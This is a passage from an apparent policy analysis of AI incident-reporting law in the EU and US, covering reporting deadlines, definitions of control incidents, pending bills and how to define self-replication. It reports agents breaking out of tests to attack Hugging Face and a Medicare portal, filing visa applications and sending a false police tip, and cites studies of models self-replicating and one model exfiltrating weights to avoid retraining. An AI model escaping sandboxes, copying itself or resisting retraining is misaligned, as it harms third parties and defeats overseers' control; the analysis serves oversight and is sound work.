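- serious, irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
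- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than the American one because it covers indirect causes and has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A single serious illness or one badly damaged factory could be enough. However, it has no equivalent of the deception clause, so it doesn't cover an AI system that deceives its developer but harms nobody. According to DLA Piper, many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and industry has widely criticized this.

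In November 2025, the Commission issued a reporting template for models with systemic risk. The template helps a provider prepare a report but does not add to the list of reportable events. According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has also published draft guidance on Article 73, a separate duty covering high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. That draft expressly excludes the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025), so a frontier developer cannot rely on the draft for its Article 55 reporting deadline.

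### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

"Without undue delay" does not tell a company which day its report is due. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies numbers. Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory sends an initial report within a period that depends on what its model led to:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
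|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the event is enough, and the signatory does not need proof. The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances.

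Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show the Commission that they comply by an adequate alternative means. Missing the Code's five-day deadline is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act. But a signatory that took a month to report would struggle to show that it had done so without undue delay, and a regulator could reasonably judge other providers against the Code's deadlines too.

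The five-day category is the most important one for loss of control, but also the least secure legally. A model that copied its weights to a foreign server would fall into it even if the copy had not yet done anything. But the Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a breach with no injury, serious damage or violation of rights is not a serious incident, so Article 55 does not require a report and the Code's deadline does not apply. The Commission could answer that the company agreed to treat such breaches as reportable when it signed the Code. Drafters who want self-exfiltration to be reportable should put it in the statute to avoid this dispute.

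### The 2026 cases under EU rules

If the AI Act applies to models in testing, which lawyers dispute, the two main cases compare with its definition and the Code as follows:

| Category | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No: Hugging Face removed the intruders within days | No irreversible disruption known |
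| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations under EU law | Possible if the agents took personal data that EU law protects | Unlikely: OpenAI found no sign that the model reached medical records, and the agency is Australian |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable: stolen credentials and copied private code | Weak: copied internal files |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | Yes | Probably |

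The argument about Hugging Face would depend on whether it suffered "serious harm to property". The company had to investigate, repair its systems and replace credentials, but the vague terms don't settle whether such costs are property damage or how large they must be to count as serious. That question doesn't arise under the Code, because the break-in was plainly a serious cyberattack. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its agents, would fall on 25 July.

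OpenAI seems to have met that date, at least informally. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made its finding public on 21 July. It is less certain that a private briefing counts as an initial report, because the Code lists what the report must contain.

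In the Medicare case, the five-day period would have started no later than 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in. The report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. A timely report to Brussels would have given a European authority the facts while the portal was still exposed, but that authority would have had no stated duty to pass them on to Australia.

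The Commission has publicly confirmed receiving a report about only one specific incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave links and clues for later agents. Four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents and found that some had tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and within days a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the company had filed an incident report.

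The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Code sets no obvious deadline for such an event, and nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting when it filed. The five-day category might apply if the attempts to exploit security flaws were serious enough. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay. The Next Web also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

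OpenAI's decision to file weakens the claim that companies can't report misbehaviour until it causes a defined harm, but it doesn't establish what they have to report. OpenAI filed after researchers had exposed the episode and the press had covered it, and a company under less scrutiny might have read the definition differently.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The agents at Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank CEP, Küsters reads this exemption as covering pre-market testing and ties Article 55's duty to report to market access. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report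 an attack by a model it had not put on the market.

By contrast, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the remark, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court disputes between the Commission and the companies.

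Two parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that come from developing their models, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* notes. That duty would make little sense if it began only at release. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

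The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit aimed at companies that deliberately try out a system on the public. The Commission could argue that testing became real-world testing when the agents reached the live internet, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in a sandbox, which weakens that argument.

The companies have the better case on the wording for a model they have never put on the market, because the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market rather than on where the effects are felt, which is the official's test. Their case is much weaker for a model already on sale, since further testing no longer comes before its release. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the research model, so the result could depend on when GPT-5.6 Sol was released in the EU and on what each model did.

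Even the Commission's interpretation would leave large gaps. The agents' seizure of OpenAI's own server had no effect on the EU market, so the Act would not cover it until the agents got out. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal had no known effect in Europe. A European regulator could not require a report until an agent reached European systems, or Europe's market in some other way.

This dispute does not arise under California's SB 53, because its duty to report covers models in internal use. But SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most of these events because they caused no injury, and the EU's definition may exclude them because the model had not been released.

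### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

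On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the matter as the AI Act's first enforcement test and linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

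In November, Virkkunen described the sequence differently, telling reporters in Lisbon that the first requests had been about outside testing and monitoring. Specific questions about the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic only on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved.

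Her explanation for the second round is the most useful public evidence so far on how the EU's duty works in practice. She said that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Each report covered a single event that the developer happened to notice, so the AI Office could not tell from the reports how often such events occur and had to ask for the total.

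The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point it had announced no formal proceedings and no finding that either company had broken the law, although the press has often called the matter an investigation.

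Bloomberg's sources also described a possible case against the companies, in which the Commission would treat the incidents mainly as a failure to assess risks during internal research rather than as late reporting. In that case, a court may have to decide whether the AI Act applies before a model's release, but it could do so without ruling on when OpenAI should have reported the attack.

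## Guidance and bills that cover loss of control without harm

The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal injured nobody, so they fall outside most of the state definitions. US agencies and members of Congress have written definitions that do not require injury, and the main incidents of 2026 would meet them. None of these definitions binds developers yet, because the agencies' definitions are voluntary guidance and the bills are still pending.

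Until a bill passes, federal law covers such events only indirectly. As the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. State laws require notice to people whose personal data a breach has exposed. But if a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test and there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm, it may have no clear obligation to disclose the behaviour unless an industry-specific rule requires it.

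### The definition of a control incident

NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition of a control incident on 16 October 2026, as part of voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

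The October definition does not mention harm, unlike NIST's earlier proposal. In slides for a workshop in May, NIST proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents", which it described as harm that results from the use or failure of AI. An incident in which an agent seized its developer's own server and damaged nothing outside would probably have fallen into neither category, but it clearly fits the October definition.

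"Significant" is the vaguest word in the definition. It could refer to the size of the action, the importance of the limit that the agent broke, or the consequences. The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed with the State Department would be significant under some of these readings but not others. The applications had no result, but the agent was acting on a live government website and nobody stopped it for months. The agencies advise developers to score the severity of incidents, so in practice each developer would decide which of its own incidents were significant.

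Because implicit limits count, an incident can occur even if the developer never wrote down the rule that was broken. For example, Anthropic had given its model a practice copy of the visa form, which implied that the model should leave the real website alone even if nobody had told it to. The agencies' examples also include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, so an incident still counts if it resulted from the developer's own mistake in setting up a test. The drawback is that people can disagree afterwards about what an instruction implied. For example, OpenAI's agents retrieved survey statistics from the Victorian Department of Health, and it is unclear how many of those statistics the department meant to be accessible.

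The operator's limits are the ones that matter, even when the damage is to someone else. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare lost nothing when its access controls kept OpenAI's agents out, but the agents had presumably broken OpenAI's limits by trying to get in, so this could be a control incident rather than a near-miss. A drawback is that a developer can reduce its number of control incidents by giving its agents wider permissions, since an agent that may contact anyone breaks no limit by emailing a stranger. Implicit limits reduce this problem somewhat, because few developers would claim to have authorised a break-in.

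### Why the AI system is the source

US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or the information on it, but in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation by a NIST computer scientist, lists several roles that AI can play in an incident: it can be the victim, help an attacker write more convincing fraudulent messages, or help a defender by acting as a decoy. A duty to report "incidents involving AI" would cover all of these, so a regulator could not tell from the existence of a report whether anyone had lost control of an AI system.

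The distinction also affects who has to report. After an ordinary breach, the victim reports because it knows what happened to its systems. When an agent is the source, the developer has the logs and the victim may not know what happened. Hugging Face could report the intrusion to law enforcement but couldn't say who was responsible, and Services Australia didn't know there was anything to report. A rule based on the source of the incident puts the duty on OpenAI in both cases. The two kinds of incident can overlap, so Hugging Face might still have to file its own report under cybersecurity law.

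A source-based definition also covers incidents that involve no computer security failure. The agencies' examples include unauthorised communications with outside parties. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police fits that description, though the model did not breach any system.

### Prompt injection and the problem of unknown causes

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection and actions by a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by building in a hidden way to make it misbehave. These events can still be cybersecurity incidents.

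The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different fixes. If an agent attacks a company because a web page told it to, the developer needs to make the agent better at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources. If it attacks without any such command, the developer has to look for the fault in the model's training, the task or the controls around it. A regulator that counted both together also could not tell how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted, which is the main thing it would want to learn from the reports.

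But the cause may be unknown when the incident begins. An engineer who gets an alarm sees an agent running commands on a stranger's server, but the instruction that led to this, if there was one, could be in any page, file or message the agent has read. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that existing frameworks do not adequately deal with "unobservable decision rationales", so an organisation may misjudge how far an incident extends and shut down more than it needs to. A developer could also delay a report by saying that it was still checking for prompt injection.

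The agencies' test depends on what an agent was instructed to do, not on what it intended, so investigators have to determine from its records whether it received a command. This is easier than establishing intent, but it can still take a long time when hundreds of agents are involved. It is also harder when agents send each other messages, as OpenAI's did. If one agent attacked a server because another told it to, it was following an instruction, though not one from its operator. The phrase "one or more" agents suggests that the agencies would treat the group as a single source, but a lawyer could argue that the agent that gave the instruction was an adversarial source for the other.

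It is better to apply the exclusion only after the first report. A developer would report any serious action that appeared unauthorised and reclassify the event if it later found an injected command. Officials would receive some reports of ordinary cyberattacks, but they would probably want to hear about those anyway. The agencies have not had to settle the matter, because their guidance imposes no duty to report. The agencies ask developers to meet their legal reporting obligations first and then to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses, including an explanation of what the agents did.

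The definitions may gain legal force before Congress acts. A law firm writing in the National Law Review expects them to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and document requests in lawsuits. It also expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A customer's contract could, for example, require its AI supplier to report every control incident within a day, including incidents that no statute covers.

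### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

In the same week, the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would not be tolerated. This White House task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is the one Hoefer described as demanding immediate disclosure. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the visa applications were its first case.

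The warning that Stan quotes does not mention a statute, a deadline in hours or a penalty. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Existing powers offer only partial support. CNA notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include concealing a known danger, and that prosecutors could use fraud and computer-crime statutes. But a company could report a control incident a month late without engaging in any of this conduct.

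Developers still have reasons to comply. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies that saw this happen will take a White House warning seriously, whatever its legal basis. But the warning is little help to a compliance officer, who needs to know which events to report and by when.

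Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Most of that list concerns attacks on AI systems or misuse of them, so an agent that acts without instruction would have to come under "other issues" unless it is listed separately in the final design. The task force gave itself until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability".

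### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Before the Hugging Face attack, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in the US House of Representatives, proposed a reporting duty based on model behaviour. He introduced his bill on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers the duty covers. The Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set thresholds, based on what a model can do or on other measures. Developers would not have to report anything until the Secretary had set those thresholds.

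A covered developer would have to report four main kinds of activity:

- Control behaviour: signs that a model is attempting to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or gain unauthorised access.
- Weights: theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights on its own.
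- Capabilities: an ability to materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or to speed up AI research without prompting.
- Near-misses: events of these kinds that were reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk, but did not happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

The first kind is the closest to the agencies' control incident. Moran's version has the advantage of explicitly naming deception and resistance to shutdown, and it covers attempts. But it has no equivalent of the word "significant". An agent that tries a forbidden command once and then gives up has arguably attempted to circumvent a safeguard. OpenAI's review of its past training and testing covered billions of runs, so even a tiny rate of such attempts could produce thousands of reports. The bill requires the Secretary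 to minimise undue burden when writing the rules, but it is uncertain how far those rules could narrow the statute's wording.

Moran's exception for evaluations is narrower than California's. California exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Under Moran's bill, behaviour in such an evaluation is exempt only if the evaluation alone elicited it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. Developers run these tests largely to predict how a model will behave in deployment, so a worrying result would often be reportable. This would give officials earlier warning, but it might also tempt developers to run fewer of these tests. The bill reduces that temptation by limiting the use of reports against the developers that file them.

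The clause on self-exfiltration needs redrafting because it is ambiguous. It covers a model that appears to be trying to exfiltrate weights or otherwise help transfer them "outside of a testing environment". That phrase could describe where the weights are going or where the attempt takes place. On the second reading, the clause would not cover a model that tried to copy its weights during a test, although the developer might have to report the attempt as a circumvention of safeguards.

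The near-miss clause is also narrower than the agencies' definition. It would require a developer to report an event that was stopped by luck or by someone else's firewall, but not one stopped by the developer's own safeguard. This rewards companies whose controls work and limits the number of reports. But officials would not hear about cases where the last of several safeguards held after all the others had failed.

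A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred. Commerce would have to require faster reports of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill does not specify how much faster. The Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to pass reports of imminent or ongoing risks to congressional leaders and committee chairs. Moran's press release, reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes the 48-hour rule as also covering evidence that a model can improve itself. Under the bill's text, such evidence would qualify only if it presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

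### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face cut off its attackers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or bodily injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, exfiltration of the weights or "loss of control" of the model would be reportable. The clauses on catastrophic harm and on deceiving the developer are much the same as California's.

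This change in wording means that a developer whose model copied its weights to a foreign server would have to report it at once, without waiting to see whether anyone got hurt. However, the FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. California's law does not either, but the omission matters less there because few incidents will meet the injury requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether an incident must be reported would usually depend on what the phrase means. Developers could argue that they lose control only when they try to stop a model and fail, which would exclude every incident they did not notice. Congress could prevent this argument by copying the agencies' definition of a control incident into the bill.

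A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The duty applies to every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, compared with Moran's maximum of $2 million a day.

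Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require developers to disclose, and have audited, recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new models largely without people). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

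Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that large developers would have to notify the Department of Commerce of major safety incidents. Outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. According to CNA, the 72 hours start when the evaluators finish their assessment, so the rule would do little to speed up news of an incident. The draft borrows language from California's AI laws. If it also borrows their definition of an incident, Anthropic would not have had to report any of its own known cases from 2026. Charlie Bullock of the think tank Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

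| Proposal | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Attempts to escape human control; theft or self-exfiltration of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near-misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Secretary of Commerce, who informs Congress | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June |
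| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration; loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement for the 24-hour notice | In the same committee; Trahan was revising it in November |
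| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents; imminent risks that outside evaluators find | 72 hours for the evaluators | Department of Commerce | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |

Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it in November.

### The 2026 cases under the new definitions

The next table shows how the agencies' definition applies to five of the incidents, and how the two House bills would have applied if they had been in force and had covered the models involved.

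| Case | Control incident | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seize OpenAI's server | Yes | Yes: circumventing safeguards, unauthorised access | Probably: loss of control |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes: unauthorised access | Yes: loss of control |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes: unauthorised access | Probably: loss of control |
| Visa applications | Probably, if significant | Doubtful | Doubtful |
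| False tip to the police | Probably, if significant | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Moran's list works well for intrusions but not for agents that use ordinary public channels. Anyone can open the State Department's form or send a tip to the police, so a regulator could hardly say the Anthropic models gained unauthorised access. It would have to rely on the clause's general closing words, which cover behaviour that undermines the operators' ability to reliably control the model. The agencies' definition handles both cases better because it depends on the limits of the task.

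OpenAI would have had a weak argument for using Moran's exception for evaluations in the Hugging Face case. It had designed the tests to make its agents hack, but it wanted them to attack the targets in the test, and they broke out and attacked a real company. The attack also suggests that a similar agent might do the same in deployment, which is enough to rule out the exception.

The deadlines would have mattered most for the server seizure, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. The FRONTIER Act, like New York's law, would have required a report by 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. Moran's seven-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. However, his broader list could have led to an earlier report than the shorter deadline. If the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May counted as circumventing a safeguard, a report would have been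 due in early June.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report to the US Department of Commerce by 15 August under the FRONTIER Act or by 19 August under Moran's bill. Both dates are more than three weeks before it first wrote to Services Australia. But neither bill's reporting provisions require a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agent entered, and nor do the state laws.

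### What Congress may do next

Neither House bill is likely to become law in its present form. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

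The sponsors would then face a more favourable Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau and colleagues report that Moran is one of three co-chairs of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and, when AI incidents happen, to assess their causes for Congress. But Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September and can still veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

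Some of the competing bills would create no duty to report incidents to an authority. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would set up a voluntary programme at NIST for collecting and tracking AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two more such bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. Such guidelines could have helped Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose agent had attacked it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran co-sponsors, would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down.

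A federal law could also weaken reporting if it replaced stricter state laws. Trahan's office told reporters that the original FRONTIER Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This would have improved reporting of control incidents, because the July text covers more events than the state laws do and sets a deadline at least as short. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, but the benefits are less certain. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could still require reports of visa applications by a runaway agent.

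## Defining the four behaviours: self-replication, shutdown evasion, concealment and unauthorised acquisition

A statute has to define each behaviour closely enough for an engineer to recognise it in a log, and has to exclude ordinary events that look the same. For example, an engineer who finds a copy of a model running on an unfamiliar server may have found a backup, an extra instance that the company's own software started to meet demand, or a copy that the model set up without permission. If the statute only uses the word "self-replication", the engineer cannot tell which of these to report.

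All four definitions depend on what the operator authorised. The three US agencies advise developers to define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action, according to the National Law Review. A developer who writes these down can compare them with what the agent did, instead of having to reconstruct what somebody meant to permit. A statute could give this record legal weight by presuming that an action was unauthorised if it fell outside the written scope or if no scope was written.

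In most experiments on these behaviours, researchers instruct an AI system to misbehave and measure how well it does. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish capability (whether a system can do something if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). A reporting rule for loss of control concerns what systems do without instruction. Capability results show how much damage a loss-of-control incident could do, but not how often one will happen.

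### Self-replication

According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing for severe risks, an agent self-replicates when it autonomously deploys a complete, functional replica of itself, including its weights, application code and runtime environment (the software needed to run it), on other machines without human supervision. This strict definition works well in a laboratory, where researchers need a clear endpoint. In a statute, it would leave out an extra copy on the developer's own machines and a copy that lacked part of the original's software.

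A statute could instead provide that an AI system self-replicates when it causes another instance of itself to run without its operator's authorisation. The instance should count even if its weights differ from the original's. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, and explores a route that does not involve copying them, in which the model writes the code that defines an offspring, the code that trains it and the training material. The first experiments use tiny models, with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so this is a remote prospect for a frontier model. A statute that defined replication as copying weights would miss this route, but it could easily be covered by adding "or a successor that the system trained to continue its work".

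An agent can also replicate without copying its weights, by starting more instances of itself through its developer's service. Most commercial agents run through software that sends requests to weights kept on the developer's computers. If such an agent opened a second account and gave the new instance its own instructions, it would have replicated itself, but the developer could still stop the copy by blocking the account. To stop a copy running on an outside machine, officials would have to find and switch off somebody else's computer. The definition should cover both kinds of copy, and whoever reports an incident should state which kind was made, because they require different responses.

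Many cases of AI replication are innocent. Companies back up weights, move them between data centres and add instances when demand rises, and many agents start helper agents as part of their normal work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which researchers asked agents to keep a service's load balanced. Starting more copies is part of that job, unless the agent exceeds a quota or ignores an instruction not to spread. The reporting exclusion should therefore cover only copies that stay within the number, location and budget that the operator set beforehand. Excluding every copy an agent makes during an authorised task would be too broad, because an agent could describe almost any replication as useful to its task.

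Air and colleagues list the signs that a replicating agent leaves: large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), new processes that serve a model, and network scanning. They add that large transfers and new model servers are routine in companies that work with AI, so none of these signs is enough on its own. An engineer would also need a record showing that the agent started the transfer or process, and would have to find no authorisation for it. Detection may also be too slow, since each replication in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

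#### What the tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models for the skills that self-replication requires. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, summarises two years of such testing, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In the report, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent across 11 replication tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent.

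These figures are success rates on simplified tasks that each cover one step, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks, so they do not mean that a model could replicate in the real world 60 percent of the time. UK AISI ran the tasks in a sandbox and used simulated payment and cloud services where it could. A real system would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The best models were also weaker at the later steps, setting up on new computers and staying there, than at obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI claims only that a model that fails these tasks probably cannot replicate, and that one that passes them all may still be unable to.

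Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told agents to break into a vulnerable server the researchers had built and install a working copy of a model there. The Claude agents ran through Anthropic's service and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. The table counts the runs in which the agent did not refuse the task.

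| Agent | Runs | Took full control of the server | Got weights onto it | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The rate of working copies also rose among OpenAI's models, from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt, and it copied itself to three more machines in a chain, with each copy attacking the next target. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

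The results need large qualifications because each target had one easy weakness and none of the defences that companies normally run, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues did not test whether a model could find exposed servers with suitable processors, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. If a criminal gives the order, the event is misuse. If anyone can download the model, there may also be no developer with logs, so a reporting duty on frontier developers would do little about such events.

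There is much less evidence that models replicate without instruction. By late 2025, UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues cite studies in which particular pressures produced the behaviour. In one, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but such an unusual situation is a poor guide to how often developers should expect it.

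#### Whether to list it

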